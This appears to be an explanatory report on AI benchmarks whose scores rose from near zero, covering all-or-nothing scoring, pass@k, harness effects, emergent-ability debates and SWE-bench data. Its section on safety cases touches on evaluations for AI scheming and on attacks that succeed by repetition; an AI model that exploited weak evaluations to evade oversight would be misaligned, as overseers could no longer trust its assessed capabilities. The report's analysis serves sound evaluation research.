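# AI benchmarks whose scores rose from near zero to substantial levels, 2023 to 2025

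## What the scores measured and why low ones mattered

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside researchers use benchmarks to compare language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and to track progress from one model to the next. The score is usually a pass rate, the percentage of tasks the model got right. Between 2023 and 2025, the best pass rates on several deliberately hard benchmarks rose from a few percent to between a quarter and three quarters, sometimes in less than a year. The best known are SWE-bench, a set of bugs and feature requests from real software projects; ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another; and FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days.

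The low scores mattered because people draw conclusions from them. Developers argue that a model is safe to release partly by showing that it fails tests of dangerous skills. The best SWE-bench scores rose from 2% to 33% in ten months, so anyone relying on a score of 2% needs to know what it shows about a model's abilities.

### From a task to a percentage

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the text of a reported issue and the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to write a patch, a file that lists which lines to change and how. The testers apply the patch and run the project's own tests. At least one of these tests failed before the real fix, and a median of 51 others check that the rest of the code still works. The task counts as solved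 only if the patch applies and every test passes, so a patch that fixes the bug but fails one of the other tests gets no credit.

This is all-or-nothing scoring. FrontierMath also uses it, giving one point for a correct final answer and zero otherwise (Our World in Data, 2026). The method makes sense because half a bug fix is often useless, and nobody has to judge how good a wrong answer was. But the pass rate reflects only completed tasks, and a model can improve a lot before it completes any.

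Giving partial credit for incomplete solutions can produce a much higher score than counting only the tasks a model completes in full. Each task in Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of legal work, has a list of criteria (the median is 56), and a model passes the task only if it meets all of them. Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark in July 2026. The model met 93.74% of the criteria on average but passed 23.58% of the tasks. On a set of tasks that Harvey keeps private, it met 94.1% of the criteria and passed 11.7% of the tasks. Someone who saw only the 11.7% would probably think the model was much weaker than it is.

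### Finer-grained signals

Partial credit is one of several measurements that can change while the pass rate stays near zero. Another is a subtask signal, which measures success on a separable step of the task. In SWE-bench, a patch has to apply, meaning it fits the files it is supposed to change, before any test can run. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, produced patches that applied on 43% of tasks and solved 2%. Subtask signals need careful interpretation, though, because a model can do better on a subtask but worse on the whole task. SWE-Llama 13b, a smaller model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained specifically to write patches, got 54% of its patches to apply but solved only 0.7% of the tasks. Presumably it had learned the format of a patch better than how to fix bugs.

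Testers can also run an assisted condition, in which they give the model part of the solution and see how much its score changes. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the files that the human programmer had edited, its score rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. When they also hid nearly all the code in those files that the programmer hadn't changed, it reached 5.9%. Finding the code to change was therefore part of the difficulty, but most of the failures remained even when the model was shown where to look.

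A likelihood signal is the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, whether or not it produces that answer. Suppose several successive versions of a model all answer "398" when asked for 17 × 24, but the probability they assign to the correct answer, 408, rises from one in ten thousand to one in fifty. The model has improved, even though its score on that question is still zero.

Then there are repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a task in one attempt, and pass@k the chance of solving it in at least one of k attempts. On Toolathlon, a test of office and web work, Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6% at pass@1 and 87.0% at pass@3. Near zero the gap can be far wider. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

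pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k.

A model with a 2% chance of solving each task in a benchmark would score about 2% at pass@1 and about 64% at pass@50. A model that always solves the same 2% of tasks, and never any others, would score 2% at both. Although their pass@1 scores are the same, the two models are very different for a safety argument, because an attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked can try fifty times.

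### The same model, run differently

A pass rate also depends on how the testers ran the model. A language model only produces text, so to open files or run code it needs surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, that supplies tools, memory and instructions. In the first SWE-bench runs, a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model then wrote its patch in one go, without running anything. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the tasks that way. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave the same model commands for searching the project, viewing a file a hundred lines at a time and editing it, plus an automatic check that rejected edits with syntax errors. With this harness, it solved 12.47%.

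The spread was wider still on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on it depending on the harness, so a score could go from near zero to substantial without a new model. Harnesses still affect much stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 74.6 to 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, when Anthropic switched harness, according to R&D World.

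The harness is one part of elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. For example, on FrontierCode, a coding test that penalises unnecessary edits, Claude Opus 5's score fell at the highest effort settings because the model kept changing more than the task required. Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the task's scope recovered the performance on most of the affected tasks.

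Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, through longer reasoning or more attempts. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported these scores and said that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

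Scores can also be low because of faulty items, which are problems where an error in the statement, answer key or grading causes correct solutions to be rejected. OpenAI's reviewers found that one SWE-bench task had a hidden test requiring a particular warning message, word for word, that the issue text never mentioned. Such errors were much more widespread in FrontierMath. In June 2026 its developer, the research organisation Epoch AI, corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, raises scores instead, because a model that has already seen the fix for a bug needs less skill to fix it. A single test can have both faulty items and contamination.

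### From a low score to a claim of safety

An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because tests show it can't do the dangerous thing, even when nobody tries to stop it. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024), developers in late 2024 were relying primarily on such arguments to rule out catastrophic harm. Testers can't let a model attack a power grid to see whether it succeeds, so they use a proxy, a harmless test that stands in for the dangerous task. As a proxy for cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) proposes "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver looks for a string of characters hidden in a practice system.

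Stripped of its qualifications, the argument goes like this:

1. A model able to do the dangerous task would do well on the proxy.
2. This model does badly on the proxy.
3. So this model cannot do the dangerous task.

If the first two lines are true, the third has to be, so any weakness must be in the first two.

Line 1 fails if the proxy is harder than the real dangerous task, or if the danger can be reached without the skills the proxy tests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much AI helps people do harm, cautions that results on proxy tasks don't always predict what happens in real decisions, especially when people and AI systems work together. It suggests checking how well a proxy predicts outcomes before extending its results to other tasks.

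Line 2 goes beyond what the testers observed, which is that one model, in one harness, with a certain number of attempts, got 2%. Concluding that the model does badly however anyone runs it takes a further argument about elicitation, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.31% when run one way and 12.47% when run another. For this reason, the standard form of the argument in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires that the model fail the proxy even after fine-tuning, meaning further training aimed at that task. It also requires that the model remain incapable for as long as it is in use, including after anyone modifies it.

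In practice, testers set a threshold on the proxy and argue that the model scores below it. A near-zero score, about 5% or less, appeals to them because it seems to leave a wide margin, but that margin can disappear in one model generation, the step from a developer's flagship model to its successor. For example, a model at 2% is 28 points below a threshold of 30%, but its successor can gain all 28 because a point on a test doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress in models.

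OpenAI used SWE-bench in real safety decisions of this sort. In 2024 it was one of several tests for whether a model had reached "Medium" risk of acting autonomously under the company's Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking catastrophic risks. OpenAI also concluded that the original test systematically underestimated what models could do. ARC-AGI and FrontierMath don't measure anything dangerous in themselves, but they are useful test cases because someone could have made the same inference from their low scores, and the later scores show whether that conclusion would have held.

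### Which rises count

A benchmark counts as a case in this report if its best score was about 5% or less and a score of at least 25% followed within two model generations. The cut-offs are arbitrary round numbers. SWE-bench qualifies partly because the test changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked for faults, but only 16% of the full set.

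This report covers only tests whose scores rose, so its cases can't show how often low scores rise. A list of four such cases would look the same whether four tests or a hundred had started near zero. The cases also can't show, on their own, that a finer-grained signal predicts a rise, since the same signal may have moved on tests whose scores stayed low. They can refute the claim that a near-zero score guarantees several generations of safety, and they can show in detail how the change came about.

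| Test | Near-zero score | Large score that followed | Recent score | What changed along the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench | 1.96%, Claude 2, October 2023 | 33.2%, GPT-4o, August 2024 | 96.0%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Subset (full set, then Verified); harness |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5%, GPT-4o, 2024 | 75.7%, o3 preview, December 2024 | 98.5%, GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Much more test-time compute; training on the public ARC tasks |
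| FrontierMath | under 2%, several models, November 2024 | about 25%, o3 preview, December 2024 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI ran the second test itself; the third score is on the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest problems |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1.5%, Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 100%, GPT-6.2, November 2026 | Same effort setting for the first two scores |

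The recent ARC scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the earlier pair of ARC-AGI-3 scores comes from Anthropic. The starting FrontierMath figure comes from Epoch AI's launch paper, the o3 figure from OpenAI's announcement of the model, and the latest figure from the technology outlet QbitAI.

The o3 preview was ARC Prize's record for test-time compute, and it was a different model from the o3 that OpenAI released the following spring. The 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified is somewhat suspect. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. It also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. OpenAI cited these findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) as its reasons for no longer reporting scores on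 the benchmark. Scores on the same subset aren't always comparable either. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that the models it re-tested did significantly better after it upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, the cleanest comparison, consists of small games without instructions. Unlike the other benchmarks' pass rates, its score depends on how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so all-or-nothing marking of whole tasks can't fully explain its rise from 1.5% to 30.2%.

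Two questions remain about each rise. Did a finer-grained measure improve first, such as partial credit, a subtask score, the likelihood of the right answer, or the success rate over many attempts or with help? And what would people have taken the low score to prove?

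## How all-or-nothing scoring can hide steady improvement

A model can improve while its pass rate barely moves, and the simplest case is a task with many steps. To fix a bug, a model has to find the right file, understand the code, write the change and avoid breaking anything else, and a mistake at any step can make the whole attempt fail.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at another any more or less likely. The chance of getting the first two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting all of them right is

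P(success) = *p*^*n*.

With 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right | Longest task the model finishes half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1% | 3 steps |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 steps |
| 0.98 | 67% | 34 steps |

A tester who gave partial credit for each correct step would score the four models at 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%, which looks like slowing progress. The same models' pass rates rise from near zero to two thirds. Improvement at the bottom of the range barely changes the pass rate. Raising step accuracy from 80% to 81% adds 0.3 points, while raising it from 95% to 96% adds more than 8.

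The last column is the length *H* at which *p*^*H* = 0.5, so *H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the formula for any success rate and uses it to argue that small gains in step accuracy can lead to very large gains on long tasks. When errors are rare, *H* is roughly proportional to one over the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that if the error rate falls by a constant proportion each year, the length of task a model can handle grows exponentially.

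Real tasks don't fit these assumptions. A model that misreads the bug report at the start will probably get several later steps wrong too. Its failures then cluster in the same attempts, which makes the pass rate higher than *p*^*n*. In the extreme case, where all the steps in an attempt succeed or fail together, the pass rate is just *p*. Models can also correct their mistakes. One that gets 80% of steps right but catches and repairs half of its errors has an effective step accuracy of 90%, which raises its pass rate on the 20-step task from 1% to 12%. A harness that shows the model its errors could therefore sharply raise scores by itself. Experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also showed that step accuracy doesn't stay constant over a long task, so the formula can't reliably predict a real benchmark score.

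### Many tasks of similar difficulty

A jump can also come from the choice of tasks, even if each one takes a single step. Item response theory, a method that exam designers use, puts a model's ability *a* and a task's difficulty *d* on the same scale and links them to success with an S-shaped logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, both measured in logits, the model succeeds half the time. The table compares a benchmark whose tasks all have difficulty 0 with one whose task difficulties are spread evenly from −6 to +6.

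| Ability | Score, all tasks equally hard | Score, difficulties spread out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 2% | 18% |
| −2 | 12% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +2 | 88% | 67% |
| +4 | 98% | 82% |

Ability goes up by two logits in every row. Each time, the score on the second benchmark rises by about 15 to 17 points, while the score on the first rises by 10 points, then 38, then 38 again. People who build a deliberately hard benchmark tend to remove the tasks that current models can solve, which makes it more like the first benchmark and starts its scores at the bottom of the curve.

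*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) gives this picture some support. It fitted an item response model to 166 runs of coding agents (language models working inside a harness) and predicted the scores of 36 held-out pairings of model and harness. The predictions were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.7 for predictions that added up the model's and the harness's usual effects in percentage points. One would expect this gap if improvements add up on the ability scale and are stretched or compressed when converted to scores. The support is modest because simply averaging the same model's other runs gave an average error of only 7.2 points.

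A sudden rise in scores on hard tasks could come from a general improvement across tasks of every difficulty or from a gain specific to hard tasks. *CurveShift* (2026) separates the two for AI agents and finds that most of the trend is general improvement. Hard tasks show an extra gain of about 0.40 logits, which by itself would raise a task's success rate from 5% to about 7%.

### The emergent-abilities dispute

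Researchers were already debating sudden rises in scores before SWE-bench existed. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as skills that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the suddenness came from how the answers were scored.

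Their explanation is the *p*^*n* argument with tokens as the steps. (A token is the chunk of text, often a few characters, that a language model produces at a time.) They assumed that a model's error per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters *N* grows, so that its chance of getting one token right is exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), where *c* is a constant and α is negative. If an answer of *L* tokens has to match exactly, the chance of getting it right is that probability raised to the power *L*. For long answers, this chance stays nearly flat as *N* grows and then rises sharply.

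"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only exactly correct answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. Scoring the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to produce the right answer, showed smooth improvement instead. On a larger set of questions, every model, including the smallest, got some exactly right, so some of the original zeros were due to small samples. For example, a model that solves 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100.

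In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that annotators had identified appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. The jumps in scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared when the researchers switched from multiple-choice accuracy to the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the correct answers. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

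This is good evidence that ability can grow while the score stays flat, but it's less useful for predicting when the score will rise. A company that needs working code cares about the pass rate, and it can't tell from a smooth edit-distance curve when that rate will rise sharply.

### What repeated attempts pick up

OpenAI tackled the pass rate directly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), before GPT-4 had finished training, the company predicted its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It worked with the logarithm of the pass rate, which followed a power law:

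−average(log(pass rate)) = α*C*^−*k*,

where *C* is the training compute and α and *k* are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. The logarithm undoes much of the compression. Pass rates of 1% and 0.01% both look like zero on a chart of percentages, but on a log scale they are as far apart as 1% and 100%.

OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups, and its predictions were accurate for most of them. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. But the method works only if every model in the comparison solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. On a benchmark where the best model scores 2%, most problems would not meet that condition.

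Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured pass rates too small for ordinary testing to detect. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until the model has got one or two right, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and divides the successes by the attempts. Small models that ordinary testing would have scored at zero succeeded around once in 100,000 tries, and the rate climbed steadily with size. Using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers predicted that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve 5.987% of HumanEval, and it solved 5.990%. That precision was partly luck, since their prediction for a second series of models was 4.40% against an actual 4.28%, and their prediction for Emoji Movie, a film-guessing task often cited as emergent, was about a fifth too high. The predicted model was also only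 1.6 times the size of the largest model used to make the prediction.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that models with near-zero scores can differ widely in how much they gain from repeated attempts. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models of the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved none even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Repeated attempts can also help stronger models on realistic problems. A DeepSeek model's score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and sampling many answers also helped on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

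To estimate pass@k without making a fresh set of *k* attempts each time, testers usually make *N* attempts, count the *C* that succeed, and calculate the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from those *N* include a success:

pass@k = 1 − (*N* − *C* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*).

One success in 100 attempts gives a pass@10 of 10%.

The method needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Without one, a correct answer among 10,000 wrong ones isn't much use. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues picked one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a second model that rated the answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

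Checking only the final answer also rewards guessing. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. A good part of that gain is probably luck, since the answers are often small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B's correct solutions to school maths problems and found sound reasoning in over 90%, but Llama-3-8B is a much better model and those problems are easier.

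More recent work has focused on what testers can infer from a limited number of attempts. This matters for security as well as for benchmarks, because attacks on AI systems often fail on a single attempt but almost always succeed with enough repetition, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. But *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that with *n* attempts per problem, adding more problems can't determine pass@k for *k* larger than *n*, unless the tester makes further assumptions about how success rates vary between problems. If a model fails a problem ten times out of ten, its true success rate could be zero, or it could be one in a thousand, in which case a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of solving it.

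Pass@k also describes only the model tested. More training can lead a model to produce solutions that it practically never would have before. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), pass@k neither predicts nor limits performance after training. So although a high pass@k alongside a low pass@1 is a reason to expect scores to rise, a low pass@k is weak evidence that the next model will score poorly.

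### Why likelihood is harder to use than it looks

Measuring the likelihood of a right answer takes far less computing power than sampling 10,000 answers. The tester feeds in the question and a reference answer and reads off the probability the model assigns to each token in that answer. Companies often don't give outsiders access to these probabilities.

Likelihood should work best on multiple-choice questions, which have exactly one right answer. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured how closely each question's score tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the log-likelihood of the right option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90%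 of questions. That fell to about 40% of questions when they divided the right option's probability by the total probability of all the options. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed similar results.

To predict a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 1% to 3%, but raises that of a wrong option from 0.5% to 4%. The probability of the right option has tripled, yet the model's answer has changed from correct to incorrect.

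Scoring a model by the probability it gives a reference answer works less well on open-ended tasks, because many different solutions can be correct. A bug may have hundreds of acceptable fixes, and the reference is only one programmer's. If that fix is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 90%, the whole fix has a probability of less than one in a billion. The model might still fix the bug nearly every time with different fixes. Hu and colleagues gave this as a main reason for sampling answers instead of calculating their probability. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) also found that a few very badly predicted tokens often dominated the total, and it softened the penalty for those tokens. This makes the measure steadier, but it still depends on one reference text.

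Then there are reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. For these models, the probability of an answer is

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer given that reasoning),

where the sum runs over every chain of reasoning that the model could write. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might give "408" a tiny probability as its first word but a probability close to 1 after writing "340 + 68". Nobody can add up all the possible chains, so a tester has to sample some and see where they lead. At that point the likelihood signal has more or less turned into a success rate over repeated attempts, and the cost advantage has gone.

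### Training the weak model on the task

Another way to find improvement hidden by a flat score is to fine-tune the model on the task and see whether the score moves. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this into a forecasting method. They found that scores start to rise in weaker models with fine-tuning than with prompting alone, and in still weaker models with more training examples. So they fine-tuned weak models on varying amounts of data, fitted a curve to the shift, and extrapolated it to predict where scores would start to rise with only a few examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. They located each of these points by pretraining loss, which falls as models get better at predicting text.

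The method was tested on OpenLLaMA, an openly available family of models. Using only versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or close to the level of guessing, it predicted when larger models would start to score above that level on four benchmarks. All four predictions were close to the true point. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the method worked from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point. For two other language benchmarks, it needed models with about half. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance covered a thousandfold difference in compute, but only for problems that the small models could already sometimes solve.

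Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Meta's three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them. Extrapolating from fine-tuned versions of the models, they estimated that scores would start to rise sharply at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

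The method needs training examples of the task and the ability to retrain the model, so it suits developers better than outsiders. Nobody knows exactly why it works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that was already coming, or bring out an ability the model already had. The method supports the requirement from Clymer and colleagues that a model should fail even after fine-tuning before anyone calls it incapable. Snell and colleagues expect it to be less effective for agents, because agents have to combine many skills and a small set of examples may not teach them all.

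### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Switching to a continuous metric does not always smooth the curve, so marking cannot explain every sudden rise. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch and tested them on 12 datasets. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. When Du and colleagues re-marked the two exam sets using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, performance still stayed flat before improving. Snell and colleagues saw the same pattern on MMLU and another question set.

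The Brier score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one, and Schaeffer's 2024 results suggest that this alone can blur a smooth trend in the likelihood of the right answer. In Du's experiments, the Brier score was already improving before the turning point. Du and colleagues reply that this doesn't necessarily mean the model was getting better at the task. Their reply is reasonable, because a model that becomes less confident in its wrong answers improves its Brier score even if it doesn't learn any right ones.

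All-or-nothing scoring does not explain other results as easily. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained small models to do addition, changing only the random seed. The results on longer sums fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure, the error on the worst-predicted token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures shifting at the same moment in training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic where the jump remains under continuous metrics. It also criticizes the statistic behind part of the 2023 paper's BIG-Bench analysis, because four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below that paper's threshold for emergence, though most people would call that a jump.

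Hu and colleagues raise a more theoretical objection to the *p*^*n* explanation. They proved that if success at each step follows the usual scaling law, success at the whole task eventually improves more slowly than that law predicts, because the hardest step limits it. Yet on five of eight tasks that asked models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success improved faster than the law predicts, which multiplying the steps' success rates can't produce. They suggest that larger models may contain several internal mechanisms for a task, with a better one taking over as the model grows, but they describe their check of this idea as superficial.

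The most recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody can yet say in general which changes in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. That seems right. A finer measure could have let testers see the rise coming where the scoring hid steady progress, but it might have shown nothing where the ability itself arrived suddenly. The experiments mostly involve small models giving short answers. SWE-bench, with its long tasks and no partial credit, is a strong candidate for a benchmark where the scoring hid steady progress, but none of these studies tested that on the models whose scores rose.

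*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) also tries to forecast sudden improvement, by predicting during training when an ability will appear. It tested the method for false alarms on 18 training runs in which the ability could never appear, and found none. With only 18 runs, though, a true false-alarm rate as high as 15% could have produced the same result.

Forecasts of this sort can fail when a new type of model arrives. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studies the opposite end of the scale, where models solve every task and scores no longer separate them. It used AI judges to compare transcripts of correctly solved tasks, then used the comparisons to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder tasks. The predictions had 5.3 times less error than a baseline that used scores alone. But when the paper repeated the test on older data, judges from late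 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025. Two of the largest rises, on ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath, came with a preview of a reasoning model.

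## SWE-bench: repairing real software, from 2% upward

SWE-bench scores began to rise before reasoning models existed. The first big gain came from changing the software around the model, and most later gains seem to have come from better models.

### From a bug report to a verdict

Jimenez and colleagues built the benchmark from pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review. They collected about 90,000 and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each change and kept the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The human fixes change a median of about 15 lines, usually in a single function.

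One task comes from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A user had reported that a setting called "sharey" accepted True but crashed when given 1, which Python normally treats as the same thing. An attempt at the task goes like this:

1. The testers restore the project's code to its state just before the human fix.
2. The model receives the issue text and some or all of the code, and writes a patch. It never sees the tests.
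3. The testers add the tests from the human fix and apply the model's patch. If the patch doesn't fit, a script tries to repair its formatting.
4. The testers run the tests. In this task, one target test checks the reported bug, and 39 regression tests check that features that worked before still work.

Claude 2, which was given the right file in this run, added a check for 0 and 1 and solved the task. SWE-Llama came close on a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool. It edited the right function but wrote the code as if a setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off failed, so the attempt scored zero.

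### Three sets of tasks

Published scores come from the full set, Lite or Verified, and scores on different sets aren't interchangeable. Lite has 300 fairly self-contained bug fixes, and Verified has the 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024.

| When | System | Full set | Lite | Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with retrieved files | 1.96% | 3.00% | |
| March 2024 | Devin | 13.86% (sample of 570) | | |
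| Spring 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.00% | |
| Early August 2024 | Best on the public leaderboard | 20% | 43% | |
| Mid-August 2024 | GPT-4o in Agentless, a harness | 16% | | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | | 49% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, custom harness | | | 70.2% |
| February 2026 | Best reported | | | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | | | 93.9% |
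| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | | | 96.0% |

SWE-bench Lite shows the early rise most clearly because its tasks stayed the same. Claude 2 solved 3% of them, and by August 2024 the best system solved 43%. The best score on the full set was only 20% by then.

To make Verified, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks from the full set, with three reviewers for each task. It threw out any task in which even one reviewer saw a serious problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject correct solutions. The filter removed 68.3% of the tasks, which OpenAI admits was probably overzealous. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many of the longest as it could and drew the rest at random.

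GPT-4o's score doubled on the new set, but bad tasks can explain only a small part of why Claude 2 scored as low as 1.96% on the full set. If about 32% of the full set is sound, as in OpenAI's sample, it contains roughly 730 sound tasks. Claude 2 solved 45 tasks in all, so even if all 45 were sound, it would have scored about 6% on a clean test.

Scores could also have been higher on Verified just because it contained more easy tasks. To check this, OpenAI grouped tasks by difficulty and found that scores were higher on Verified within the groups too. The difference was clearest in the two easiest groups, which had the most tasks.

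### What the first results could have told a forecaster

The subtask signal in the original experiments was whether a patch applied, but SWE-Llama's results showed that this is a poor guide to whether the patch works. The table gives results for more models, all given retrieved files and tested on the full set. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Model | Patches that applied | Tasks solved | Share of applied patches that solved the task |
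| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 53.6% | 0.70% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.6% | 3.79% | 8.1% |
| Claude 2 | 43.1% | 1.97% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26.9% | 1.31% | 4.9% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 26.3% | 0.17% | 0.6% |

The share of patches that applied was also a poor measure of progress from one model to the next. Between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, it rose by only 3.5 points, while the share of tasks solved nearly doubled. In a second condition, where both models saw only the relevant code, the share of patches that applied fell from 68% to 48%, while the share of tasks solved rose from 5.93% to 9.39%. The last column tracks progress better, but it includes the pass rate, so it is hardly an independent early signal.

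Partial credit didn't reveal much hidden ability either. Jimenez and colleagues gave the models the files that needed editing, then sorted the patches that applied by which tests they passed.

| Outcome of the patch | Claude 2 | SWE-Llama 13b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every test passes (solved) | 110 | 91 |
| All target tests pass, but a regression test fails | 26 | 10 |
| Some target tests pass, and all regression tests | 15 | 10 |
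| Some target tests pass, and a regression test fails | 20 | 16 |
| No target test passes, and nothing breaks | 471 | 672 |
| No target test passes, and something breaks | 436 | 397 |

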